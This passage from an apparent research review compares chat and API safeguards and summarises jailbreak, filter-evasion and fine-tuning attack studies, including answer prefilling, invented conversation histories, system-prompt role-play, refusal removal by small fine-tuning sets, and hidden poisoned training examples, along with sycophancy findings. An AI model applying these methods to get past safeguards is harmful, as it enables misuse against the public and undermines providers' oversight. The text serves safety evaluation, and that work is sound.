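Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found sharper differences with a single request. They asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim that migration threatens the "genetic interests" of ethnic groups. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web but scored the claim 25 in all 20 runs through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat refused only through the API, in 6 of 20 runs that month and 3 of 20 in February 2026. When Scarso and colleagues tested later versions of the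 two models, neither refused.

The claim is offensive, but rating it gives nobody a dangerous capability, and one request can't establish how often either product refuses in general. The test does show that a model can refuse a request all 15 times in chat yet not refuse it through the API. The GPT-5.1 result also shows that the API isn't always more permissive than chat.

### Conversations with troubled users

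A safeguard added to a chat product may protect the user rather than people the user might harm. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a user drifts into delusion or conspiracy thinking. They ran 14 opening situations, including mania and fears about vaccines, through GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API, which produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model wrote the user's messages, and research assistants pasted them into ChatGPT by hand. The research assistants also noted harmful behaviours in each reply, such as encouraging a delusion, and protective ones, such as suggesting outside help, and graded their strength from 1 to 3.

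GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. The chat version also referred users to help 40 times as often, which implies that the API version hardly ever did. With GPT-5, by contrast, the chat version was slightly more harmful and less protective than the API version. Each version of each model was tested in only 14 conversations, and the human graders agreed only moderately with each other, so the small GPT-5 difference is weaker evidence than the large GPT-4o one.

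OpenAI had added a router to ChatGPT that sends sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. Kirgis and colleagues note that researchers cannot test this router at scale through the API. Safeguards like this could help a person in crisis, but adding a helpline number to a draft email does not hinder a fraudster.

The chat product can also be more compliant than the API. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, collected 57,000 responses to accounts of personal conflicts, many from people whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. ChatGPT softened criticism, accepted the user's version of events or took the user's side more often in chat (82% against 64% through the API), as did Claude (64% against 45%) and Gemini (57% against 47%). DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did so less often in chat. In a test that told a conflict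 from both sides, it cleared both parties 43% of the time in chat and 82% through the API.

On that two-sided test, Klem and Peters found ChatGPT 5.3 to be 24 points more sycophantic in chat than through the API. Wang and colleagues, who used the same source of conflicts and scoring rule, found GPT 5.3 Instant to be 3 points less sycophantic in chat, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The studies may have differed in account type, instructions or date, any of which could matter. The gap between a chat product and an API appears to depend on the details of the test as well as the provider.

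A chat product that remembers past conversations may also adapt to its user. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, asked 15 volunteers to fill in Russian-language personality and mental health questionnaires, and then give them to the chatbots they regularly used. Every volunteer's scores correlated with their chatbot's, though the chatbots tended to score higher on several hostility and aggression scales. The match is weak evidence of adaptation, because people and models may tend to score high on the same scales. A model's answers to a hostility questionnaire are also poor evidence of whether it would help someone commit a crime. Wang and colleagues had turned memory off and used fresh sessions to keep past conversations from affecting their comparison.

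### Whether both sides ran the same model

All these comparisons assume that the chat interface and the API serve the same model. Outsiders cannot confirm this because they cannot inspect the model's parameters, and a provider may sell two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) under one name. Wang and colleagues matched each chat product to an API model by its name, the provider's documentation and release information. Kirgis and colleagues relied on OpenAI's statement that certain API models exist so that developers can evaluate what ChatGPT uses.

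Wang and colleagues kept the questions, visible account settings and scoring the same for the chat interface and the API, and varied the system prompt, sampling settings and reasoning effort. They could not observe the checkpoint, the servers that ran it, any hidden routing of users into experiments, or any filter that acted before the answer reached the screen, any of which could cause a gap. A paired test can therefore establish that two products behave differently without identifying which part is responsible.

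A provider deciding whether to withhold an API needs to know what causes any difference in refusals between the API and the chat product. If the chat product refuses more because it has an added filter or runs a different checkpoint, the provider could add that filter to the API or sell that checkpoint through it. It could then get the same benefit without limiting everyone to chat.

The products also change while researchers study them. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with a test from August. The model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour in August, but by October it showed far more protective than harmful behaviour. Scarso and colleagues found that the average score of the web version of xAI's Grok 4 for the pseudo-scientific claim rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks, while the API score stayed at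 about 25.

Refusals can change in the same way. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent the same encyclopedia text to several APIs every two weeks. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse Israel-related material much more often, with no public announcement. A paired test therefore describes a provider's products only at the time of the study, since the provider could later remove a difference between them or create one.

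### The missing attacker

The paired design also leaves out much of what makes an API useful to an attacker. Researchers send the same prompts to the chat interface and the API, and leave other settings alone or match them where they can. Even if the refusal rates are equal, the API could still be easier to misuse, because an attacker could use its extra controls after a refusal.

The people in these tests, real or simulated, did not try to get past the safeguards either. Wang and colleagues' questions were harmless, and the simulated users in Kirgis and colleagues' study were confused or distressed. Lipphardt and colleagues included violent requests, but they sent each one once per interface, in plain words and with no follow-up. Claude's 15 refusals on the web were replies to 15 copies of the same prompt. A determined person would have changed the wording after the first refusal, as testers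 do in jailbreak experiments.

None of these studies ran a paired test of misuse, which would give two groups of similar skill the same harmful goal and the same amount of time. One group would have only the chat product and the other only the API, and each could use every control its interface offers. The researchers would then compare how much usable help each group got, what that help cost, and how many accounts the group lost.

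## Jailbreak tests: what prompts achieve and what an API adds

Unlike the paired tests, jailbreak tests simulate a persistent attacker. Researchers take a list of harmful requests, reframe or disguise each one, and count how often the model gives a harmful answer. They often work through an API, but most of the resulting prompts are plain text that anyone could paste into a chat window, so a provider that offers only a chat product still has to defend against them.

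### Typed prompts against the model alone

Until recently, refusal training alone did little against prompts written to defeat it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, run without the production filters. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 5.8% of the prompts about high-risk biology and 59% of those about cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 97.3% and 91.5%, respectively.

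These prompts make the older model look worse than it is in everyday use, because OpenAI had attacker models write them to beat earlier GPT models. Astra had also trained against attacks of this kind. As a check, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in Astra's training.

A refusal rate per attempt overstates the protection against someone who keeps trying, so OpenAI ran a second test in which attackers could read each answer and change their approach over several turns. A model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra again did better than its predecessors. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, also scored well, but OpenAI warns that some of its higher scores may come from a tendency to refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

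### Typed prompts against filters

Users of a hosted product also have to get past its filters, which most jailbreak studies ignored. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks against the model and the filters together. They collected 417 harmful requests in ten categories and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They tried ten attacks on five small open-weight models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, though not every attack on every model. Six filters checked the prompts, and five of them also checked the answers. One of the six was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a detector.

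Without filters, the most successful attack on GPT-4 Turbo got harmful answers to 97% of the requests, and the most successful attack on GPT-4o got harmful answers to 76%. The table's second column gives the share of jailbreak attempts on these two models that each filter missed, from the easiest attack to detect to the hardest. The other columns come from a separate test with undisguised requests.

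| Filter | Jailbreak attempts missed (%) | Plain harmful requests caught (%) | Harmless requests flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0–50 | 77 | 5 |
| LlamaGuard | 0–48 | 96 | 6 |
| PromptGuard | 0–29 | 100 | 100 |
| InjecGuard | 0–67 | 47 | 6 |
| GradSafe | 3–100 | 97 | 12 |
| o3 | 0–6 | 99 | 14 |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, and that earlier studies probably overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. Even when filters miss an attack, the model may still refuse or give a useless answer.

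But PromptGuard caught many of the attempts, and it also flagged every harmless request, so no provider could use it in this form. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on o3, which missed very little but took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per sample. LlamaGuard took about 0.03 seconds but missed up to 48% of attempts, depending on the attack.

When most users are honest, even a low false-alarm rate means that many flagged requests are innocent. If one in 100 requests on these sensitive topics were harmful, LlamaGuard would flag about six innocent requests for each harmful one it caught. The harmless requests in the test were deliberately hard to classify, such as one for a history of bomb technology, so a filter would make fewer mistakes on ordinary requests.

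The study's larger weakness is that most of its attacks were designed to beat a model's refusal training, not a filter. Xin and colleagues also lacked the budget for long series of attempts. Someone who knows a filter is there will look for ways around it, and Anthropic has paid people to do that.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters named after a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain that a model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each item on the list. Software translates and rewords the examples and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains two classifiers, both language models, on the results. The input classifier checks the request. The output classifier reads the answer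 as it is generated and estimates after every token whether the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer stops.

In testing, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged a response. One tester's apparently complete success depended on that error.

For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively participated. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was looking for a universal jailbreak, one approach that works on nearly all requests in a field, because a novice building a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) over two months. None of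 their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives.

The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, which made it unusable for real customers. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computing power and had a longer list of permitted content. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference that could be due to chance, and increased the computing required by 23.7%. In an automated test on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

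In February 2025 Anthropic opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, reports 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, none of them before the last two days, and one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. Two conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not fix weaknesses in the classifiers as people found them.

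Further testing showed that some disguises worked because one classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request and answer together. Glukhov and colleagues' proof about disguised text does not cover this kind of filter.

To save computing power, Cunningham and colleagues then added a lighter first stage, so that the more computationally demanding classifier ran only on suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already produced this activity, and it passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Ball and colleagues' result about fast filters does not apply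 to the probe, because it uses the model's internal activity.

Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight weapons questions, though the questions and payments changed over time. In the table, a serious jailbreak got the system to answer more than five questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Ordinary requests refused (%) |
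|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The clearest gain is the lower cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to show that. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 serious jailbreaks, so finding only one could easily be luck. The three newer systems together give better evidence of progress, because testers found eight serious jailbreaks in them, while the earlier pair's rate would predict about 19.

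Anthropic's API has such classifiers too, which weakens the case for withholding the API, at least for the subjects the classifiers cover. Sharma and colleagues caution that they tested a chatbot with fixed questions, so their results don't show how well the classifiers work in other settings.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the experts had found one for every system they had tested. These jailbreaks produced forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model without safeguards.

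The time required had risen sharply in one area, biological misuse. An expert broke one leading model in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. A model released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences, and it found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

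Most other subjects had much weaker protection. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of AISI reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies also put open-weight models at 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Cybersecurity defences improved later. The technology news site The Decoder reports that in spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided, including long tasks with tools. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that gave help with exploits, and the company added protections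 against them.

These times show how long specialists took to discover the attacks. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice who obtains a finished jailbreak can skip that work. If an expert spends seven hours breaking a defence and then publishes the jailbreak, everyone else may be able to get past that defence in a few minutes until the provider fixes the weakness.

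### Controls that only an API offers

An API customer can do more than type a message, and several of the extra controls bear directly on refusals.

An invented conversation history that shows the assistant helping with similar requests can make a model more compliant, because the model uses its earlier replies as a guide to how it should behave. Chat users can imitate this by writing made-up exchanges in one long message. Sharma and colleagues note that an established jailbreak of this type works on models without classifiers, yet none of the successful reports in their bounty programme used it. Control over the history therefore adds least where a model accepts long messages and most where it has been trained to discount conversations quoted inside them. Anthropic's check on saved reasoning only partly prevents invented histories.

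Writing the start of the model's answer was a more powerful control, because refusal training mostly affects the first few words. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion reported in 2024 that they had jailbroken every Claude model they tested, either with this control or with a prompt carried over from another model. A chat user could have typed the carried-over prompt, so jailbreaking did not always require the control. Several recent models no longer let users write the start of the answer, so this result is weak evidence about the newest APIs.

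Providers still let API customers write the system prompt because businesses need it to adapt a model to their products. A customer can use it to weaken refusals by describing a false setting in which a harmful request looks legitimate. Models are also trained to give the system prompt more authority than a user's message. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. This protects a chat product, where the provider writes those instructions, but offers no protection from an API customer who writes them.

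The effect of the system prompt is less clear. Anthropic lists role-play, "often through system prompts", among the most successful strategies in its public challenge, but doesn't give a separate success rate. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, protective instructions caused only a short delay, which suggests that an attacker gains little by removing them. However, this is weak evidence about weapons-related requests to a current model.

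Automation helps an attacker search for jailbreaks because a program can try thousands of variations without tiring and keep those that come closest to working. Paid testers made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system in Cunningham and colleagues' study without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme found several with automated tools and substantial effort, though their skill may explain part of their success. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Both results suggest that automation matters most where the defences are strong.

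Rate limits and bans can slow this search if accounts are hard to replace. Failed attempts can also make later ones harder. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company applies stricter model behaviour to accounts it considers higher risk, refusing a wider range of cyber requests. An attacker who raises suspicion during the search may therefore face stricter safeguards than other users do.

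More feedback, such as the token probabilities that OpenAI has now restricted, also speeds up the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI gave the private companies testing Astra a special API that showed which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request, and says this let them probe weak points far more systematically than with ordinary access. Ordinary API customers don't get this information, so the companies' failure to find a severe jailbreak is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than the same result from customers would be.

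### What counts as a harmful answer

All these success rates depend on how researchers decide which answers are harmful. Paying experts to read thousands of answers is too expensive, so researchers use software to judge them. Early studies searched for stock refusal phrases and counted every other answer as a success, including nonsense.

StrongREJECT, a scoring method that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, tries to exclude empty compliance. It gives a refusal zero. For any other answer, a language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is:

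(specific + convincing − 2) / 8

A convincing answer (5) with only moderate detail (3) therefore scores 0.75. An answer that agrees to help but contains almost nothing specific scores much lower, although a simple search for refusals would count it as a full success.

Other scorers define a successful jailbreak differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on two sets of human-labelled answers. JailbreakRadar accepts incomplete or fictionalised help if it is relevant to the request, while JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer. JADES breaks the request into smaller questions and weighs how well the answer deals with each. The same answer can therefore pass one scorer and fail another even if both apply their own definitions correctly.

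On the first set, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench, a specially trained classifier, 88.3%. On the second set, which left out refusals and kept the harder cases, more than a third of the answers that JailbreakBench's scorer counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. JADES came first on both sets, although its creators had assembled one of them.

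Such errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failures in the first set as successes, so it would have reported a 5.8% success rate for a similar set in which every attack failed. A provider that claims to have cut successful attacks from 5% to 2% therefore needs a more accurate scorer, or people to check the apparent successes.

Paid testers have a reason to exploit the grader. Anthropic's grader counted the details each answer shared with what an unrestricted model would write. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports in the bounty programme mostly exploited this method. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details. Many of these answers scored higher than their usefulness to a real attacker would justify.

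None of these scorers tests whether the instructions work. AISI warns that a model's compliance may not reflect the actual risk, because the answer could be wrong or a novice might not be able to use it.

### The jailbreak tax

A successful jailbreak can also make the model less capable, a loss that Nikolić and colleagues called the "jailbreak tax" in 2025. A model that has to decode a disguised question, keep up a fiction or write in an unusual form has less capacity left for the problem, and rewording a question may change its meaning.

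Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy using harmless questions with known answers. They gave Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond, first in plain form and then under two jailbreaks that disguised both the question and the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and to 49% with the other.

The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first jailbreak removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. Someone who used the first jailbreak to get technical advice would receive answers that sounded expert but were usually wrong, and a novice would have trouble telling which ones to trust.

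The bounty programme produced a similar result. Sharma and colleagues gave a sample of the testers' prompts to a model without refusal training, and only about 16% of the answers had enough of the expected detail to count as harmful. Refusal training lowered the figure to 14%, and the two classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Most of the prompts would have failed even without safeguards, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to disguise them.

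The loss of detail in jailbroken answers matters most in long projects. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester, and otherwise gets a partial one. For a process with ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. An attacker with some expertise could fill in the gaps or ask again, so the obstacle would be smaller for the people best placed to do harm.

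Not every jailbreak greatly reduces a model's ability. The two that Cunningham and colleagues measured differed widely in this respect, and they expect attackers to develop others that preserve more of the model's ability. Answers obtained with AISI's universal jailbreaks were already nearly as accurate as those of an unguarded model. Providers therefore can't rely on this loss of ability as a safeguard, but tests that measure only how often a model complies will still overstate what many attackers gain.

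### What typed prompts leave for the API to add

On subjects where a model's safeguards are weak, typed prompts already achieve most of what an API attack could. If an expert can break a model in 10 minutes with a published weakness, a fabricated conversation history or custom system prompt would add little, and withholding the API would mainly inconvenience developers. The API still matters for fraud and other misuse that depends on volume.

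On the best-protected models, ordinary prompts about biology and cybersecurity now fail so often that finding one that works can take a specialist many hours. Automation shortens the search. A provider that offered such a model only through a chat product could slow the search by limiting messages and closing accounts. Anthropic's public challenge suggests this benefit is limited, since participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model, or about 80 for each hour of work. But a real chat product would probably have banned many of them before they got that far.

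The restriction would also have to cover everyone who might look for a jailbreak. If the chat product and the API use the same model and filters, one API customer can find a prompt that chat users can copy. A jailbreak that consists of a single message will transfer more easily than one that needs a special system prompt. A provider that already sells API access would therefore protect chat users more by quickly fixing jailbreaks in both products than by removing further controls from the chat page.

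## Fine-tuning tests: what further training does to safeguards

A fine-tuning service changes a model's parameters, where its refusal training is stored, while jailbreaks leave them unchanged. The standard method adjusts the parameters only to make the model more likely to write the answers in the customer's examples. Unless those examples happen to include refusals, nothing in this method maintains the model's tendency to refuse, so the provider has to preserve it in some other way.

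### Why refusal is easier to lose than knowledge

A model learns chemistry or programming from an enormous amount of text. Refusal training comes afterwards and teaches the model to decline some requests without removing what it knows about them. Further training can therefore undo the refusals, even unintentionally, and leave most of the knowledge in place.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, showed this with two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained copies on ordinary instructions and answers from a public collection, adjusting every parameter in some copies and using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in others. LoRA is a lighter method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. The researchers then sent each copy a standard set of harmful requests and had GPT-4o mini judge the replies. They checked for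 changes in the models' knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Model and method | Harmful requests answered: before (%) | After 100 harmless examples (%) | After 5,000 (%) | MMLU score: before (%) | After 100 (%) | After 5,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all parameters | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
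| Qwen, all parameters | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of ability after 100 examples as mild, which is accurate for Qwen but understates Llama's loss. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and Llama lost almost a third of its margin above that. After 5,000 examples it did barely better than chance, and its answers to dangerous technical questions would probably have been worthless.

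The LoRA results show more clearly that a model can lose refusals while keeping most of its knowledge. Training on 100 examples did not weaken refusals. After training on 5,000, Llama answered 44.8% of the harmful requests but lost only 3.3 points on MMLU. LoRA may be closer to what a paying customer would get, since *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) describes hosted fine-tuning as a low-rank method. Qwen's refusals weakened much less under the same training, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

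Extra refusal training before fine-tuning provided little protection. Guo and colleagues gave two versions of Llama this training, and then neither answered any of the harmful test requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, one version answered 85.7% of the harmful requests and the other answered 59.6%.

They then looked inside the second version. As it processed a harmful request, the internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the retrained one, at the point where the answer begins, restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Ten safety examples were also enough to return both versions to zero harmful answers. A model that had forgotten what a harmful request looks like probably wouldn't have relearned it from ten examples,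 so the damage seems to lie in the last step, where the model turns its recognition of harm into a refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which studied Llama 3.1 8B after training on ten harmful examples, also concludes that general forgetting doesn't adequately explain the loss.

It is less obvious why training on cookery or grammar should affect refusals at all. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from evidence that refusal depends on a small number of directions in parameter space, or combinations of parameters that change together. A random change to a model with billions of parameters should barely move it in those directions. If 100 directions out of 8 billion mattered, only about one part in 80 million of a random step's squared length would lie along them.

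Training steps aren't random, however. Springer and colleagues prove that training can begin by avoiding the sensitive directions and still curve towards them, because the slope that it follows changes along the way. Let t be the training time and γ the strength of this bending. The distance x that the model moves in the sensitive directions then grows at least in proportion to γt². The damage grows with the square of that distance, multiplied by λ, a measure of how sharply behaviour changes in those directions:

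damage ∝ λx² ∝ λγ²t⁴

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so a customer might see no change in one test and a large change soon afterwards. The proof covers only early training, and it measures damage by how much less likely the model becomes to give the ideal reply, rather than by the number of harmful answers.

Guo and colleagues used two published selection methods to test whether a provider could avoid accidentally weakening safeguards by removing the harmless training examples that conflict most with refusal. Even after fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least with refusal, Llama answered more than half of the harmful requests.

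### The first attacks on commercial services

OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. By October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues had removed most of the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). The fine-tuned model complied with nearly all of 330 test requests that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited. Ten examples with no openly harmful content had a similar effect, which suggested that screening uploads for harmful text would not be enough.

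Fine-tuning on popular harmless data sets also weakened the safeguards, though less. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students and assumes that the original refusals still work. If they don't, anyone who finds the tutor's public chat page could misuse the weakened model without using a fine-tuning service.

When OpenAI gave researchers access to fine-tuning for GPT-4, it added a filter on the training data. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, found that the filter rejected openly harmful data sets, even one with only ten examples. But it accepted a set of 100 harmless examples, and training on them raised the share of harmful requests GPT-4 answered from 0.8% to 71.2%. The researchers worded the requests to encourage an answer, but they used the same wording before and after training, so the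 wording alone doesn't explain the increase. Another harmless set, ten times as large, raised the share only to 1.3%, so the content of harmless data can matter more than the amount.

Pelrine and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4 on a dataset with 15 hostile examples about Hillary Clinton hidden among harmless ones. The model then answered neutral questions about her with misinformation. A company that trains on its users' messages could pick up a few such examples without noticing.

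### Commercial models in 2025

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) retried the attacks of 2023 and found that they no longer worked on commercial services. The researchers, most of them at the non-profit FAR.AI, developed stronger attacks and tested them on the most powerful models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune.

| Developer and service | Models tested | Stronger model the developer already offered | Uploads screened |
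|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own API | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4 in part | o3 | Yes |
| Google, Vertex AI | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in part | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
| Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Opus 4 | Yes |

None of the three developers sold fine-tuning of its most capable model. GPT-4.1 was recent, but Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, was more than a year old. An attacker who wanted the best available help with a difficult task had to choose between a weaker model fine-tuned not to refuse and a stronger one that still had its safeguards.

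Murphy and colleagues sent each tuned model 60 harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. Their most effective type of attack consistently scored 0.8 or more. They also tried several strong jailbreaks on the same commercial models without fine-tuning, and none reached 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash or 0.5 on the others. On these models, fine-tuning helped an attacker considerably more than a good prompt did.

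For these attacks, a training job on a commercial service cost $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours. The attack on GPT-4.1 took less than an hour in total, including about ten minutes of the researchers' own time.

The models also kept most of their ability. Murphy and colleagues gave four OpenAI models 570 questions from MMLU. GPT-4.1 mini got worse, but the other three scored about as well as before. An attacker who fine-tunes a model can therefore largely avoid the jailbreak tax, the loss of accuracy that often comes with a disguised prompt. Murphy and colleagues conclude that anyone who releases a fine-tunable model is "simultaneously releasing its evil twin", and that developers should first establish that the model could not cause severe harm even with no safeguards.

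However, StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct, and MMLU contains no questions about making weapons. The requests were also single questions, so the results provide little evidence about long tasks with tools.

Claude 3 Haiku predates Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the filters that made jailbreaks about weapons much harder to find. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 85.2% on expert-level questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons despite those classifiers. A helpful-only version, which has no refusal training, scored 89.4%.

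### Screening the data and testing the result

The simplest defence is to scan the uploaded examples and reject a data set that contains too many harmful ones. Murphy and colleagues got past this kind of screening on OpenAI's and Amazon's services, but it restricted what they could upload. Results from Google's service, which had no such screening, show how much the restriction mattered. Gemini 1.5 Flash's harmfulness score was about 50 percentage points higher after training on openly harmful data than after training on the kind of data that passed the other companies' filters. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points, because the less harmful data had already removed most of its refusals.

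A provider can also test the fine-tuned model by sending it harmful requests before the customer can use it. This catches models that have generally stopped refusing such requests, whether or not the customer intended it. It can miss a model that complies only when requests are worded in a particular way. One version of GPT-4 fine-tuned by Pelrine and colleagues answered 3.5% of harmful requests as originally worded but 80.8% after the researchers reworded them.

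Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, combined both checks. Their auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after training, and run tests of its own design. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tried it on eight attacks from earlier research, all of which had got past OpenAI's screening, and on five harmless jobs. The agent audited each job 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how many of the attack audits it flagged when the score threshold was set to allow false alarms on either none or 1% of the audits of harmless jobs.

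| What the agent could use | Attacks flagged with no false alarms (%) | Attacks flagged with 1% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 0 | 1.4 |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| The training data | 18.1 | 23.1 |
| Data, questions and the standard set | 1.9 | 35.6 |
| Data, questions and a set adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3 | 47.7 |
| All tools | 6.2 | 56.2 |

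The agent improved most when it could use the training data to guess how the attacker would phrase requests, and then test the model with requests phrased that way. Beyond that, the figures are unstable. The agent with every tool had the best result at a 1% false-alarm rate, but when it couldn't run its own code, it flagged only 4.2%. Each figure rests on 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm.

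In some of the false alarms, harmless training had in fact weakened the model's refusals. Egler and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem. The provider has to decide whether to withhold a model from a customer who did nothing wrong.

At a large service, even a 1% false-positive rate would produce many false alarms. If one job in 1,000 were an attack, then out of 100,000 jobs the auditor would catch 56 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 999 harmless jobs, or about 18 for every attack it caught. The attackers it caught could also try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, someone with three accounts would get at least one model through about 82% of the time. The auditor caught some kinds of attack far more often than others, so an attacker who learned which kinds it missed would succeed more often.

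### Why checking examples one at a time is not enough

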